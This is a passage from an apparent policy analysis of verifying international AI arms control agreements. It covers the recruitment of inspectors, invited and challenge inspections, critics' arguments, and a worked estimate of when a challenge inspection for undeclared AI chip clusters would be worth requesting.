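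Finding independent experts could be difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A roster the size of the UN's current one, which lists 649 experts, would equal about an eighth of that number, and many of its members would work for companies under suspicion or for their competitors. A permanent inspectorate would also have trouble recruiting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at the leading AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million. An agency could probably find staff to count chips more easily than staff to judge whether someone has disguised a training run, which takes rarer skills.

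A visit at the host's own request would be the easiest to arrange, and AI companies already invite outside evaluators on similar terms. A government that had suffered an AI-assisted attack could use such a visit to have its findings confirmed, as Britain did after Salisbury. An accused government could try to clear its name, as Armenia did in 1992. But an invited visit avoids the difficulties of a challenge inspection mainly because inspectors can't go where the host does not want them. If they find nothing wrong in the building the host chose, they can't rule out a violation in another. An accuser could also ignore the visit, as Russia did with Georgia's invitation to the Tbilisi laboratory.

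### The critics

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose AI arms control agreements altogether. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They also think inspection can't work, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They would instead deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise for as long as the United States and its allies control them, which by the estimates they cite is five to ten years.

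They are right that no inspector could follow the use of finished models from hour to hour. But they go too far in extending this claim to computing power, since inspectors can count chips. Their own policy depends on knowing where chips go, and they describe how poorly chips are tracked now. Singapore has charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Better tracking would help both export controls and inspections. The difference in legal systems is another reason to want inspectors in China, because the United States could not rely on Chinese courts.

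Their historical argument is harder to answer. After the First World War, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not act, so more inspections would not have helped much. If the United States and China would not act on proof of a violation, designing a better way to obtain it is largely wasted effort.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) is more sympathetic to agreements but doubts that better technology will make them easy. He begins with the early 1963 nuclear test ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' calculations. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections. MIRI's limit of 20 inspections a year would face the same kind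 of bargaining.

He describes a loop in which a state that fears espionage restricts access, and the restrictions leave doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more certainty, which requires more access and increases the fear of espionage. AI speeds this up because better analysis can extract secrets from data that looked harmless when a state shared it. For example, a series of reports confirming only that a site kept to its limit might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

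Daley thinks the loop can be slowed but not broken. He wants monitoring systems that let the inspected state check exactly what information left the site. He also wants joint tests of how much a system can detect and how much it leaks, done before governments commit to positions. Scientists from many countries did such work for the nuclear test ban, which took two decades. He also calls for a rapid challenge process, because an agency that discovers a run after someone has copied the model is too late to give a warning.

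Daley's argument is weaker for simple inspections. Harack and colleagues think a person walking through a data centre would see little beyond the layout, the hardware and its connections, which is what an inspector comes to see. Daley would reply that even this shows how much computing power a state could mobilise in a crisis, which is a drawback at a military site. An agreement that relied mostly on counting chips would still be less exposed to the loop than one that tried to establish what each chip had computed.

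### When a request would be worth making

This example uses the same illustrative accuser as the one for chemical inspections, which is 80 per cent sure of a violation, gains 10 points from proof and loses 5 from a clean report. Here it suspects an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips and has a 60 per cent chance of picking the right building if the cluster exists. If it picks the right building, inspectors who arrive within a day find the chips 80 per cent of the time, because 1,250 servers are hard to remove past guarded exits. Inspections would therefore prove 48 per cent of real violations (0.6 × 0.8). Because the accuser is only 80 per cent sure that a violation exists, the overall chance of proof is 0.8 × 0.48, or about 38 per cent. The other rows assume different chances of detection.

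| Case | Real violations proved | Value of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared cluster | 48% | +0.8 |
| Undeclared cluster, with an automatic trigger that cuts the cost of a clean report to 2 points | 48% | +2.6 |
| Finished run at a declared site, no earlier records | 10% | −3.8 |
| Finished run at a declared site, meters and logs already in place | 70% | +3.4 |

The chemical example came out at −1.4, so on these assumptions an AI challenge inspection would work better than a chemical one against undeclared chips and worse against a finished run that nobody had recorded. The figures are guesses, but the difference between the two AI cases is probably real, because undeclared chips are bulky and are themselves a violation.

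Inspections under an AI agreement would therefore have a fair chance of being used if the agreement combined continuous monitoring at declared sites with a blocking rule for undeclared ones. Automatic triggers would make their use more likely. Under the paper's draft, the value of a request would hardly matter in a dispute between the United States and China, because the accused country could refuse it.

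Higher stakes could cancel the advantage. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance may think refusing inspectors is worth almost any penalty, and Daley doubts that a country in that position would accept monitoring at all. Progress in training methods would also reduce the advantage. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by two thirds a year, then in three years about 370 chips could do what takes 10,000 today. Those chips would fit in 47 servers, which a few trucks could take away before the inspectors arrived.
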